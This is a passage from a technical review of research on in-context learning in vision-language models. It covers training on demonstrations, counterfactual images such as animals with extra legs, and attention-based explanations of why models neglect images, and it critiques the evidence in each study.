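DARA trains on the task it is later tested on. Recent work has instead trained models on a wide range of other tasks, aiming to make them better at using any demonstrations they are given. This allows a fairer test of in-context learning, because the models are tested without updating their weights on the test task.

Shabtay and colleagues built MIME, a training set of 23,578 prompts with hidden rules such as counting the sides of polygons, transforming grids and doing arithmetic with numbers at the corners of a triangle. Training on MIME raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average on the five TrueMICL tasks from 59.0% to 76.2%, about the same as Claude Opus 5. Accuracy on Clock Math rose from 12.8% to 62.8%, although MIME contains no clocks. The original model could probably read the clocks well enough but didn't infer what to do with the numbers.

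The trained model also depended more on its demonstrations. It scored 88.6% with four correct demonstrations and 10.0% with four that showed a different rule, while the untrained model fell from 66.6% to 16.4%. Following the wrong rule is good evidence that the model takes its rule from the prompt. When the researchers trained the model on the same prompts but with the rule stated, it scored only 78.9% with correct demonstrations, perhaps because it could ignore the examples during training.

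Li, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write out the rule behind the demonstrations before answering. Its average accuracy across eight sets of tasks from VL-ICL Bench and TrueMICL rose from 49.7% to 72.3%. A version trained only by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers and for reasoning in the right format, reached 68.2%, so most of the gain didn't require examples of how to infer a rule.

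Both training sets include arithmetic and counting, which also appear in the tests. Shabtay and colleagues checked that their test images looked different from the training images, but a model could still have learned to expect arithmetic rules. That expectation would make it better at choosing among familiar rules without helping it with an unfamiliar one.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ActICL*, trained models to find their own demonstrations as well as use them. Faced with a query, the model can take four actions:

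1. It searches a bank of solved examples, describing the kind of image or question it needs, and gets short previews without answers.
2. It reads the most promising examples in full.
3. It adds examples to its prompt or removes them.
4. When it judges the prompt sufficient, it submits it, and a fresh call to the same model or another one answers the query.

The model first imitates its own successful attempts, then learns by reinforcement. The reward for a set of demonstrations is

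R = r − λ₁(T/B₁) − λ₂(A/B₂)

where r is the average score of several answers written with those demonstrations, T is their length in tokens and A is the number of tokens used to find them. B₁ and B₂ are the budgets for each, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the costs count. Separate rewards train the model to answer well from the demonstrations it has chosen.

The table shows accuracy on VL-ICL Bench in percent, with four demonstrations in the last three columns.

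| Model | No demonstrations | Random | Chosen by similarity | ActICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.3 | 56.2 | 69.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 35.1 | 53.8 | 74.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.6 | 62.8 | 81.4 | 91.3 |

ActICL beat similarity retrieval by 10 to 21 points, possibly because the trained model chooses more useful demonstrations or because it is better at inferring a rule from the ones it has. Better choices could also make copying easier, for instance if the model finds a photo of the same kind of object with its name attached. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave models the same demonstrations before and after training, and the trained versions did better. They ran this comparison on benchmarks such as MathVision, a set of mathematics problems whose answers don't depend on the demonstrations, but not on VL-ICL Bench.

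## Using demonstrations to override what a model expects to see

When a picture shows two digits and a hidden operation, a model has little reason to expect one answer over another. Demonstrations are harder to follow when they conflict with an answer the model already favours. Researchers have created this conflict by pairing ordinary pictures with false answers, as flipped labels do in text, or by pairing true answers with pictures of unexpected things, such as a peacock with three legs.

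### Flipped answers to yes-or-no questions

Xu and colleagues (2024) gave VLMs prompts that each contained eight demonstrations with "yes" and "no" swapped. The questions came from *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a test of whether VLMs describe things that aren't in a picture. A question might ask whether the grass in a photo is green. They scored the replies against the true answers, so a model that followed the swap would score below 50%.

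None of the models adopted the swap when the demonstrations were chosen randomly or had similar images. But when the demonstrations had similar questions, the accuracy of the open models, which had no instruction tuning, fell well below 50%. GPT-4o gave the true answers no matter how the demonstrations were chosen.

Xu and colleagues think similar questions helped because the text of the demonstrations conveys the swap, but copying is a better explanation. Eight random demonstrations follow the swap just as consistently, so a model that could infer the rule should have managed with those too. AMBER's 7,628 attribute questions come from a few templates and only 1,004 photos, so many are nearly identical. For the query "Is the grass green?", the retrieved demonstrations have the same question about other photos. The grass in those photos is usually green, so the swapped answers are mostly "no".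 A model that repeats "no" would then appear to have learned the swap, even if it ignored every picture.

The model may still have learned the rule, because several questions about grass might make the swap easier to notice. Photos of brown grass would distinguish learning from copying, because a model that had learned the swap would answer "yes" when asked whether the grass is green, while one that copied would still answer "no". Xu and colleagues don't report separate results for such photos, or results for a simple vote over the retrieved answers.

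GPT-4o evidently didn't copy. Xu and colleagues suspect that it detected the swap but that its safety training kept it from stating falsehoods. This is a guess, and instruction tuning may instead have strengthened GPT-4o's prior, as it did in some text models. Substitute labels would help to decide between these explanations. If "foo" meant yes and "bar" meant no, GPT-4o could follow the demonstrations without saying anything false.

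### Unanswerable questions and letters in a word

Xu and colleagues also tried two tasks that they think are rare in pretraining. In one, the right response is to say that the question can't be answered from the picture. In the other, the model counts how often a letter occurs in a word shown as an image, such as the r's in "strawberry". The table gives accuracy in percent with no demonstrations and with eight random ones.

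| Model | Unanswerable, none | Unanswerable, eight | Letters, none | Letters, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 12.0 | 76.2 | 19.6 | 70.2 |
| Emu1-14B | 0.4 | 37.6 | 24.6 | 79.4 |
| IDEFICS-80B | 2.0 | 59.6 | 36.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 33.4 | 77.4 | 91.4 |

The gains on unanswerable questions are weak evidence of better judgement, because all 500 test questions were unanswerable, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would score 100%. Xu and colleagues included answerable questions among the candidate demonstrations to discourage this, but without answerable test questions they couldn't check whether it worked. Some of the questions are also not clearly unanswerable. In an example from *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024), which introduced the dataset, six of ten people answered "yes" when asked whether a bird was female, but the expected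 reply is "I don't know".

Letter counting has a similar problem. Most letters in a word appear only once, so a model might score well by always answering "1", and Xu and colleagues don't report what accuracy that would give. Emu1 scored exactly 79.4% with each of three ways of choosing demonstrations, as one would expect if it nearly always gave the same answer. GPT-4o's 91.4% is harder to explain this way.

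### Animals with the wrong number of legs

Unusual pictures can test a model's expectations without asking it to say something false. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on such pictures without help. The models answered every question about familiar, unaltered subjects correctly, but when the pictures were edited to give birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, they counted the legs correctly only 2.1% of the time. About 94% of their wrong answers were the usual number for the animal.

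Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised their average accuracy by less than 2 points across the seven kinds of picture in the study, which suggests that they had not simply taken the question to be about the species. In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. They tested 24 VLMs on pairs of images in which a small edit changes the right answer, and even capable models sometimes repeated the old answer.

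Demonstrations gave mixed results. Vo and colleagues showed two models a normal animal and an animal with an extra leg, both correctly labelled. In another version, they added "which has been verified" to the labels and included a hint that the animal in the query had an unusual number of legs.

| Prompt | o4-mini, correct | o4-mini, usual number | GPT-4.1, correct | GPT-4.1, usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
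| No demonstrations | 0.2% | 97.3% | 9.5% | 79.7% |
| Two demonstrations | 1.8% | 80.5% | 25.3% | 70.7% |
| Two, with verified labels and a hint | 8.3% | 13.0% | 60.8% | 30.4% |

The reasoning model, o4-mini, sometimes wrote that it doubted the labels, although they were correct. With the hint, it mostly stopped giving the usual number of legs, but it was right only 8% of the time because it had not learned to count them. GPT-4.1 improved much more, so Vo and colleagues overstate the result when they say in their summary that demonstrations don't help.

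### Real and counterfactual images side by side

In October 2026, Kun Wang and colleagues at Princeton University published a larger and better-controlled test, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They blame the earlier failures on too few demonstrations and too little variety in the demonstrated answers. They also object that a model can learn to flip answers or say "I don't know" without looking at any picture. That is true of a model that only copies answers, but a model that really reverses its answers has to judge the picture first.

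Kun Wang and colleagues used five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. The "real" images match what a model would expect. For the "counterfactual" images, Google's Gemini changed only the property in question, producing a pink raven, for example, or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Gemini also generated or redrew the real images so that the two sets would look alike. Two people answered the question for each image without knowing the intended answer. The researchers kept an image only if both people answered correctly and found no fault with it. They rejected 426 of the 936 counterfactual candidates.

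The prompts contained up to 32 demonstrations, balanced as evenly as possible across the answers and between real and counterfactual images. Repeating the most common answer in the prompt therefore didn't help, and neither did always avoiding the usual one. Each result is an average over ten sets of demonstrations.

Demonstrations helped much more with counterfactual images than with real ones. If they only taught the answer format, they should have helped about equally with both. With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 points on counterfactual images and 2.9 on real ones. The 32-billion-weight version gained 15.1 points on counterfactual images and lost 1.6 on real ones. The table gives the changes by task, in points.

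| Task | 32B, counterfactual | 32B, real | 235B, counterfactual | 235B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Animal colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The direction results are the least clear. In that task, objects face up or down in every counterfactual image and in none of the real ones. The demonstrations show several objects labelled "up" and "down", so part of the gain may come from learning that these rare answers occur. Kun Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this task can't separate the effect of an unusual pose from the effect of a prior about the particular object.

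### Five families of models

Kun Wang and colleagues report that the benefit extends to five VLM families, with overall gains of 9.7 to 30.3 points from 16 demonstrations, but their results by task don't support this for every family. The last column below averages the five task gains, weighted by the number of images.

| Model | Reported overall accuracy | Reported gain | Range of task gains | Gain implied by the tasks |
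|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9 → 79.6 | 9.7 | 3.0 to 20.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1 → 64.7 | 15.5 | −1.2 to 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1 → 74.5 | 30.3 | 6.5 to 44.5 | 19.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4 → 70.6 | 18.3 | 0.6 to 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2 → 86.6 | 11.5 | −0.8 to 34.4 | 11.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 hardly benefited on the individual tasks, and neither improved by more than 1 point at counting legs. Their overall gains are larger than their gains on any single task, which is impossible for an average, so the overall figures must be wrong or come from a different set of images. The large effect is well supported for Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but doubtful for these two models.

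Accuracy also depended heavily on which demonstrations were used. Qwen3-VL 32B averaged 53.7% accuracy at counting legs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across sets of 16 demonstrations.

### Whether the models look harder or just distrust the usual answer

Real images leave less room for improvement, which could by itself make the gains look concentrated on counterfactual ones. Kun Wang and colleagues answer that Qwen3-VL 32B scored 86.9% on real images without demonstrations, so it could still have gained 13 points and gained none. They also calculate the share of errors that demonstrations remove:

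error reduction = (accuracy with 16 − accuracy with 0) / (1 − accuracy with 0)

On animal colours, the 32B model's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on counterfactual images, cutting its errors by 89%. On real images it fell from 91.7% to 87.9%, increasing errors by 46%. Elsewhere, the study gives the same model's counterfactual gain as 15.3 points rather than 26.7, but either figure contrasts clearly with the loss on real images.

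For counting legs, the lack of room is a more serious problem. The detailed results by task cover ten of the models, and seven of those ten scored exactly 30.0% without demonstrations. That would happen if 30% of the images were real and the models got all of those right and every counterfactual one wrong. The study lists 90 real and 110 counterfactual images, but the 32B model's results fit a split of 30% to 70% much better:

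0.3 × (−7.0) + 0.7 × 32.6 = 20.7

This equals the overall gain reported for that model. If the split was 30% to 70%, accuracy on the real images started at or near 100% for most of these ten and could only fall. But in a separate table, from runs that always used the model's most probable next token, the 32B model scores only 68.2% on real images, so the published numbers aren't enough to tell whether this is what happened.

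Real accuracy may have fallen because the demonstrations taught the models to avoid the usual answer, as the hint did with o4-mini. The demonstrations may instead have led the models to count legs rather than recall the number, and counting is more error-prone.

Distrust of the usual answer can't by itself explain the colour results. There are six possible colours, so a model that rejected the usual one and guessed among the rest would be right 20% of the time, far below the observed 96.7%. Distrust could explain more of the gain in counting, where there are five possible answers and the same strategy would be right 25% of the time. Qwen3-VL 32B reached only about 36% on counterfactual animals. Gemma 4 31B reached 70%, so it must have been counting much of the time.

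The best evidence that demonstrations do more than make the model distrust its expectations comes from demonstrations without any animals. Sixteen examples of counting plain shapes raised the 32B model's accuracy on animal legs from 32.1% to 43.5%, about half the gain from animal demonstrations. Circles on a blank background can't teach a model that animals may have the wrong number of legs. They may have shown that odd numbers are acceptable answers, but they also showed that the task is to count what is in the picture. Demonstrations about animal colours raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, and those about traffic signs lowered it. Replacing the images in the animal demonstrations with blank ones reduced accuracy to 28.4%, below the level with no demonstrations.

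The effect also held when the prompt stated the prior directly. Kun Wang and colleagues put a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question. Without demonstrations, this lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%, but 16 demonstrations still raised it to 51.0%.

### Attention to the peacock and attention to its legs

To see what changes inside the models, Kun Wang and colleagues used two methods that translate each visual token's vector into words. In the picture of the three-legged peacock, they use "prior cues" for tokens that translate as "peacock" and "grounding cues" for tokens that translate as "leg". They then measured the average attention per token from the answer to each kind of cue.

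With 16 demonstrations, attention to prior cues fell and attention to grounding cues rose in all four models tested. In Qwen3-VL 32B, attention to the average prior cue fell by 0.0029, which is large given that attention spread evenly over an image's 256 tokens would give each token 0.0039. But a shift in attention doesn't show that the prior cues had caused the errors.

Kun Wang and colleagues therefore blocked the answer's attention to the prior cues, without giving any demonstrations. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of random tokens that were neither kind of cue. The table shows percent accuracy on real and counterfactual images combined.

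| Model and task | No demonstrations | Random tokens blocked | Prior cues blocked | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, legs | 32.1 | 28.2 | 46.3 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, colour | 80.3 | 83.8 | 95.3 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, shape | 86.4 | 79.2 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, legs | 40.9 | 36.5 | 58.8 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, colour | 82.5 | 82.5 | 91.7 | 92.8 |

Blocking tokens takes information away from the model, so it can't teach the model to recognise colours or count. When accuracy improves, the model must already have had some of that ability. The experimenters did help by specifying which word the method should look for, such as the animal's name. In the opposite test, hiding the grounding cues from the 32B model when it had 16 demonstrations lowered its accuracy at counting legs from 54.4% to 24.3%.

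Other studies also find abilities that models have but don't use. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of a small VLM's vision encoder, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The complete VLM scored 49.7% because it almost always answered "4". The classifier's task may have been easier than counting legs, since adding a leg can leave other traces in an image. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) has models describe a picture and uses fixed rules to produce the final answer. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B by 6 to 8 points on three sets of questions. Across the eight smaller models in the study, most of the corrected answers were based on accurate descriptions.

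### Small models and shuffled labels

The smaller versions of Qwen3-VL gained less, and their gains were not concentrated on counterfactual images. The 8-billion-weight model even lost 11.5 points on counterfactual images when recognising the direction of an object. Kun Wang and colleagues think small models use demonstrations mostly to learn the format.

They tested this by shuffling the answers among 32 demonstrations, in versions of the tasks with plain shapes and no misleading prior. The largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1% without demonstrations to 57.5% with the shuffled ones, while the 2-billion-weight model's went from 63.7% to 63.4%. The small model's accuracy didn't depend on whether the answers matched the images, just as random labels don't affect some small text models. The large model did worse than with no demonstrations, as GPT-J did on film reviews, so it must have used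 the pairing of images and answers.

Besides ignoring demonstrations, small models can do worse with them. Qwen3.5 4B counted circles among other shapes with 95.0% accuracy without demonstrations and 23.3% with 16 correct ones. Kun Wang and colleagues suggest that 16 or 32 demonstrations may make the prompt too long, at over 100,000 tokens. But they report 256 tokens per image for Qwen3-VL. At that rate, the 17 images in a 16-demonstration prompt would take only 4,352 visual tokens, so length is an unlikely cause unless Qwen3.5 uses far more tokens per image.

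### Choosing an ability or creating one

Demonstrations helped less when the counting was hard. On counterfactual animals, the gains were smaller for four and five legs than for lower numbers. Kun Wang and colleagues then removed the prior altogether, using 450 images, each showing 8 to 16 plain shapes. The effect of demonstrations varied from one number to the next, and with 10 or 15 shapes the model did worse than without them. If demonstrations could teach a model to count this many shapes, accuracy should have risen throughout. Some of the variation is chance, because there were only 50 images for each number, but a large and general improvement would have been visible.

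They conclude that demonstrations help a model select an ability it already has and don't reliably strengthen one it lacks. They describe this with a weighted average like the one in the Bayesian account of task recognition, but taken over ways of answering. The model can recognise the peacock and recall that birds have two legs, or it can find the legs and count them. Demonstrations move probability from the first way to the second.

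Part of this argument is circular. Kun Wang and colleagues treat a corrected error as a sign that the model already had the ability, which assumes that a few demonstrations can't create it. The blocking experiment is better evidence because it involves no demonstrations. Qwen3-VL 32B also named the colours and shapes of plain figures with 100% accuracy before it saw any examples, so it already had those abilities.

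Choosing between known ways of answering is learning in the broad sense used by Min and colleagues and by Lampinen and colleagues, since earlier examples improve later answers. The larger models also come close to the strict sense, because shuffling the answers harms their performance. But this isn't task learning, because the question already specifies the task of counting the animal's legs, and the model could count legs before it read the prompt. De Wynter's definition also requires a low error rate on new cases, and an accuracy of 54% doesn't meet that requirement.

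The failure with 8 to 16 shapes doesn't show that demonstrations can never create an ability. A picture of 13 shapes labelled "13" gives a model the answer but not a way to keep track of the shapes while counting. Labelled examples are better suited to conveying a rule, such as a hidden operation on two digits, but none of the five tasks requires the model to work out a rule.

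## Where vision-language models lose the rule they inferred

Shabtay and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B write down what each image shows before answering, which raised its average accuracy on operator induction and Clock Math from 44.8% to 99.8% when the prompt gave only a general instruction. The model scored the same when they supplied the images' contents as text from the start. It can evidently read the digits and clocks and infer the rule from words, but it often fails to infer the rule directly from the pictures. Writing the contents down also gives the model extra steps to work in and singles out the numbers as relevant, so the result doesn't show which part of the process goes wrong.

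Researchers have proposed several explanations. The image encoder may lose detail, or the visual tokens may be poorly aligned with the model's representations of words. The model may infer the rule but apply it too late, or it may attend too little to the images. Its training may also have included few tasks that required learning rules from pictures.

### The same puzzle in words and in pictures

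Wang and Li created an odd-one-out puzzle in two versions, one that lists the objects in a sentence and one that shows them in a picture. Each puzzle has objects in two colours and two shapes, with one colour and one shape in the minority. If there are five blue circles, a grey circle and a blue star, the answer is "grey" when colour counts and "star" when shape counts. Demonstrations with answers such as "green" and "red" reveal that colour counts.

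The correct answer depends on colour in half of the 1,000 queries and on shape in the other half. Without demonstrations, even a model that perceives the images perfectly can't tell which one applies. It would score about 50% whether it always named the odd colour, always named the odd shape or picked one of them at random. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Words, no demonstrations | Words, four | Pictures, no demonstrations | Pictures, four |
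|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 88.4 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 91.4 | 44.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 89.7 | 48.0 | 78.8 |

The zero-shot scores with pictures are just below 50%, so the models probably recognised the objects fairly well. If a model always names an odd colour or shape and gets it right in a share *a* of the pictures, its zero-shot accuracy is *a*/2. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *a* would be about 90%. Recognition errors would then explain only about 10 of the 36 points the model falls short by with four picture demonstrations. The estimate is rough because the same model scored even lower zero-shot with words, which require no visual recognition.

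Picture demonstrations still raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained slightly more from pictures than from words, while the other three models gained 9 to 31 points less from pictures.

Qwen2-VL gained little on TrueMICL's version of this puzzle from demonstrations without images, even though a model could in principle find the rule without the pictures, because "green" and "red" are obviously colours. The gap between words and pictures may have narrowed since. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 95.8% on the TrueMICL task that Shabtay and colleagues call "Shapes", which appears to be the same puzzle.

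### Building the rule and applying it

Wang and Li sorted the wrong answers into two types by checking whether the model named a colour or a shape. If colour is the relevant feature in the example above, "star" names the wrong feature and "blue" names the wrong colour. Both types were more common with pictures than with words. A model that answers "star" may never have inferred the rule, or may have inferred it and not applied it. One that answers "blue" may just have misread the query picture.

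To look for the cause, Wang and Li divided the process into two stages, building the rule from the demonstrations and applying it to the query. They then measured attention layer by layer:

1. In the early layers, the answer in each demonstration attends to its picture with no clear focus.
2. In the middle layers, this attention concentrates on the right object, such as the grey circle for the answer "grey". It does so whether or not the model goes on to answer the query correctly.
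3. In the later layers, the focus fades.
4. The last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, pays almost no attention to the demonstration answers and the objects they refer to until the later layers.

They found the same sequence with 50 questions about more realistic images, in which they marked the relevant regions by hand. In the middle layers, the demonstration answers typically attended 3 to 9 times as strongly to the relevant regions as to other regions. In Gemma-3-12B, attention from the last token to the demonstrations was about ten times as high from layer 29 onwards as in layers 10 to 20.

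Wang and Li conclude that the models build the rule in the middle layers but fail to apply it to the query, because the rule is no longer reliable by the time the last token attends to the demonstrations. Their measurements don't establish either claim. When the word "grey" appears beside a picture, a model could attend to the grey object just because the word describes it, without detecting that its colour is the odd one out. That would also explain why this attention appears equally when the final answer is wrong.

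Even after the focus fades, the hidden state at "grey" can retain what it gathered in the middle layers, and a later layer can read it from there. Induction heads in text models also depend on information that an earlier head has put in place. So it may be normal for a model to apply a rule some layers after building it. The same measurements for the text version would show whether the delay is specific to pictures, but Wang and Li don't report them.

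### Changing the attention to images

To test for a causal effect, Wang and Li made the models spread their attention evenly over the image tokens. The scores with demonstrations come from a smaller set of 290 queries, so some differ from those above.

| Model | No demonstrations | Four | Four, attention flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.6 | 78.5 | 52.2 |
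| Gemma-3-12B | 44.6 | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.0 | 78.6 | 0.0 |

Flattening removed most or all of the gain from demonstrations, which shows that the models need to attend to particular parts of the images. But losing the rule can't by itself explain Gemma-3-27B's score of zero, since a model without the rule should still be right about half the time. Flattening must have damaged that model more generally, and it may have done the same to the others to a lesser degree.

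Even the scores near 50% are ambiguous. A model may still identify the odd objects but no longer infer whether colour or shape counts. Or it may infer from the demonstration answers that colour counts but fail to identify the rarer of the two colours, which would also make it right half the time. Wang and Li could have distinguished these cases by sorting the wrong answers as before. They could also have measured how much flattening attention impairs visual perception by doing it in prompts without demonstrations.

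Their proposed remedy, Mapping-Guided Inference, tries to repair the second stage without further training:

1. It finds the layer in which the demonstration answers attend to the images most selectively. It measures this by entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of attention that image token j receives. Lower entropy means a narrower focus.
2. It marks the image tokens that receive more than 1.5 times the average attention in that layer.
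3. In later layers, it multiplies the attention from the query to those tokens, by 2 in the TrueMICL tasks and by 6 in OK-VQA, then rescales the total.

Across four models and four tasks, accuracy rose by 0 to 1.1 points, averaging about half a point. On the tasks with 290 queries, one query is 0.34 points, so the largest gain there is about three more correct answers. Most of the tuning results also correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 290, which suggests that Wang and Li chose the settings on the test queries. When Shabtay and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3-VL-8B, the average over 11 tasks did not change, just as with DARA. If the main problem were that models fail to attend to the right parts of the demonstrations, the method should have raised accuracy more.

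### Inserting the task directly

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) provide better evidence, in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, that models can fail to apply the task. They used six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the colour of a food, and gave the models five examples in words or pictures. The query was always a picture. They either put the examples in the prompt as usual, or extracted a task vector from them and inserted it into a prompt containing only the query. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

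| Model | Word examples in prompt | Vector from words | Picture examples in prompt | Vector from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 | 18 | 51 | 43 | 31 |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9 | 31 | 18 | 20 |

The models evidently formed a usable representation of the task from the word examples, but they failed to apply it to a picture in an ordinary prompt. They often described the picture or repeated parts of the prompt instead. Inserting the vector corrected many of these failures.

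Inserting the vector from the picture examples, by contrast, raised Mantis-Fuyu's score by 2 points and lowered Idefics2's by 12. If a model had built an equally good representation from pictures and only failed to apply it, insertion should have helped here too. Luo and colleagues suspect that having to recognise what is in each picture first makes the representation noisier, which would place part of the loss in the first stage. All six tasks draw on facts the models already knew, so the experiment tests whether they recognise a task rather than whether they learn a new rule.

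### Visual tokens that become word-like too late

Models also do worse with pictures than with words when there are no demonstrations. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, studied this in three VLMs with five tasks, including counting and arithmetic. Each task had a text version and a single-image version. They identified the circuit for each version, meaning the attention heads and neurons that mattered most, then exchanged parts of the circuits between versions.

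Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer hardly affected performance, but swapping the parts that process the image or the equivalent text reduced it to the level of random components. The visual tokens gradually came to resemble their text equivalents, but mostly in later layers, after the model had already passed information from them to the question and the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues therefore ran each image through the model twice. On the second run, they replaced the visual tokens' states in earlier layers with the more word-like states from later ones. This raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. They tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, which probably exaggerates the benefit. As a control, they did the same with the text versions, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases.

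This could also explain why Qwen3-VL-8B does so well after transcribing images. Once the model has written "3" and "5", those digits enter the first layer as text, and every layer can use them. On this account, the rule comes late because the model recognises the picture's contents late. But the experiment used no demonstrations, so it can't show how much of the few-shot gap is due to late recognition.

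### Small transformers with two kinds of input

A trained VLM can't show what would have happened under different training. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, a different group from the Huang and colleagues who tested demonstrations with rationales, therefore trained two-layer transformers on artificial data. An item is a list of numbers generated as

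x = (μ + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

Here μ is the typical item of a class, η is random noise and ε sets how much items of the same class vary. Each demonstration has one item from each of two modalities and one label for both items. A prompt contains eight demonstrations and a query pair, and at least one demonstration belongs to the query's class.

Huang and colleagues trained the transformer in two stages, as is done for many VLMs. They first trained it only on the modality that stands in for text. They then added the modality that stands in for images, using a small network to convert its items into the form the transformer already used. They tested the model with new classes or reassigned labels, so labels memorised in training were no help.

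The transformer needed far less variety in the second modality than in the first. After training on 8,192 classes in the first, it reached high accuracy with only 256 in the second. Huang and colleagues infer that the first stage creates the ability to learn from demonstrations and the second only connects a new kind of input to that ability.

This asymmetry comes from the order of training and the layout of the prompt, not from anything special about either modality. When Huang and colleagues trained both modalities together from scratch, variety in the second mattered more. In prompts where each class appeared four times, accuracy was 56% to 59% with 2,048 classes in the second modality, however many classes the first had, and 88% to 96% with 8,192. In these prompts, the label comes directly after the item from the second modality, which makes that item the easiest for an induction circuit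 to use.

Removing only the attention head that looks back one token cut accuracy from 97.0% to 19.9%, and removing only the induction head cut it to 6.2%. In the first stage, the models learned to take their answer from the labels in the prompt. In the second, they almost always did this already, and accuracy rose as the induction head got better at picking the right label.

The quality of the second modality's representation also mattered. As its items became longer lists of numbers, both accuracy and a measure of their alignment with the first modality fell. Adding an encoder pretrained on the second modality helped more than enlarging the connecting network. When the second modality was handwritten characters, more accurate encoders led to better in-context learning. In this setting, at least, weak encoding and poor alignment limit what a model can learn from its demonstrations.

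### Whether the small models predict the large ones

In the single-modality stage, larger transformers were more likely to memorise labels and needed more varied data than smaller ones before they used the prompt, but in the two-modality stage they needed less varied data. Huang and colleagues present results on VL-ICL Bench as confirmation that multimodal in-context learning improves with size. The average score rose from 30.6% to 32.9% between Qwen2.5-VL's 3B and 7B versions, and from 24.5% to 35.0% between IDEFICS-9B and IDEFICS-80B.

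This is weak support. Most of the IDEFICS gain comes from two tasks. On one of them, deciding whether two photos show the same kind of object, accuracy rose from 0% to 28.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 8.5% on operator induction, yet Wang and Li measured 77.6% for the same model on TrueMICL's version. A difference that large probably reflects the prompts or the scoring more than the model's ability to infer an operation.

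The evidence about attention heads carries over better. Of the ten heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B that most consistently attend to the previous token, seven were among the top 20 of 576 in the text-only model it was built from. Huang and colleagues then tested the VLM on photos with two made-up names, where guessing gives 50%. Removing its top five induction heads lowered accuracy from 74% to 58%. But Huang and colleagues used only 50 queries and don't report removing random heads for comparison. They also didn't spare heads that carry function vectors, a precaution that made a large difference in text models.

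The small transformers learned to find a matching item and repeat its label. That is a good model of learning made-up names, but not of the odd-one-out puzzle, where the correct answer may not appear in any demonstration. Their second training stage also consisted entirely of prompts with demonstrations, so the finding that little variety is enough doesn't imply that a VLM can learn to use demonstrations from ordinary captioned images.

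### Treating neglect as a matter of attention

The August 2026 paper *Taming Visual Neglect* turns its theory about when images are worth using into a method called VIB-ICL. The method estimates how much information the images add to the text, then sets their weight to

α = max(0, 1 − λ/I)

where I is the estimated information and λ is a threshold, set to 0.15. Images that add 0.1 get a weight of 0, those that add 0.3 get 0.5 and those that add 0.6 get 0.75. The method also selects the demonstrations whose images seem most informative.

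With eight demonstrations, the method raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on TrueMICL from 52.1% to 63.6%. DARA reached 58.9%, and the method without its change in attention weights reached 59.4%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the model could use the images better than it normally does, and that part of the problem is how it divides its attention.

The paper defines its central quantity in two incompatible ways. It initially defines the quantity as how much the demonstrations increase the information that images add to the text, but in one theorem the quantity is that information itself. For a question about the colour of a bus, the query image could add a lot of information while the demonstrations add none, so the quantity would be large under the theorem's definition and zero under the initial one. The formula for α uses the theorem's definition, so it could increase a model's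 attention to images even when the demonstrations are useless.

The starting score is also surprisingly high. Shabtay and colleagues measured 18.9% for LLaVA-1.5-13B on five TrueMICL tasks, averaged over one, two and four demonstrations. Different tasks and prompts could explain some of the 33-point difference, but probably not all of it. The experiments used only older models.

### Which explanation fits best

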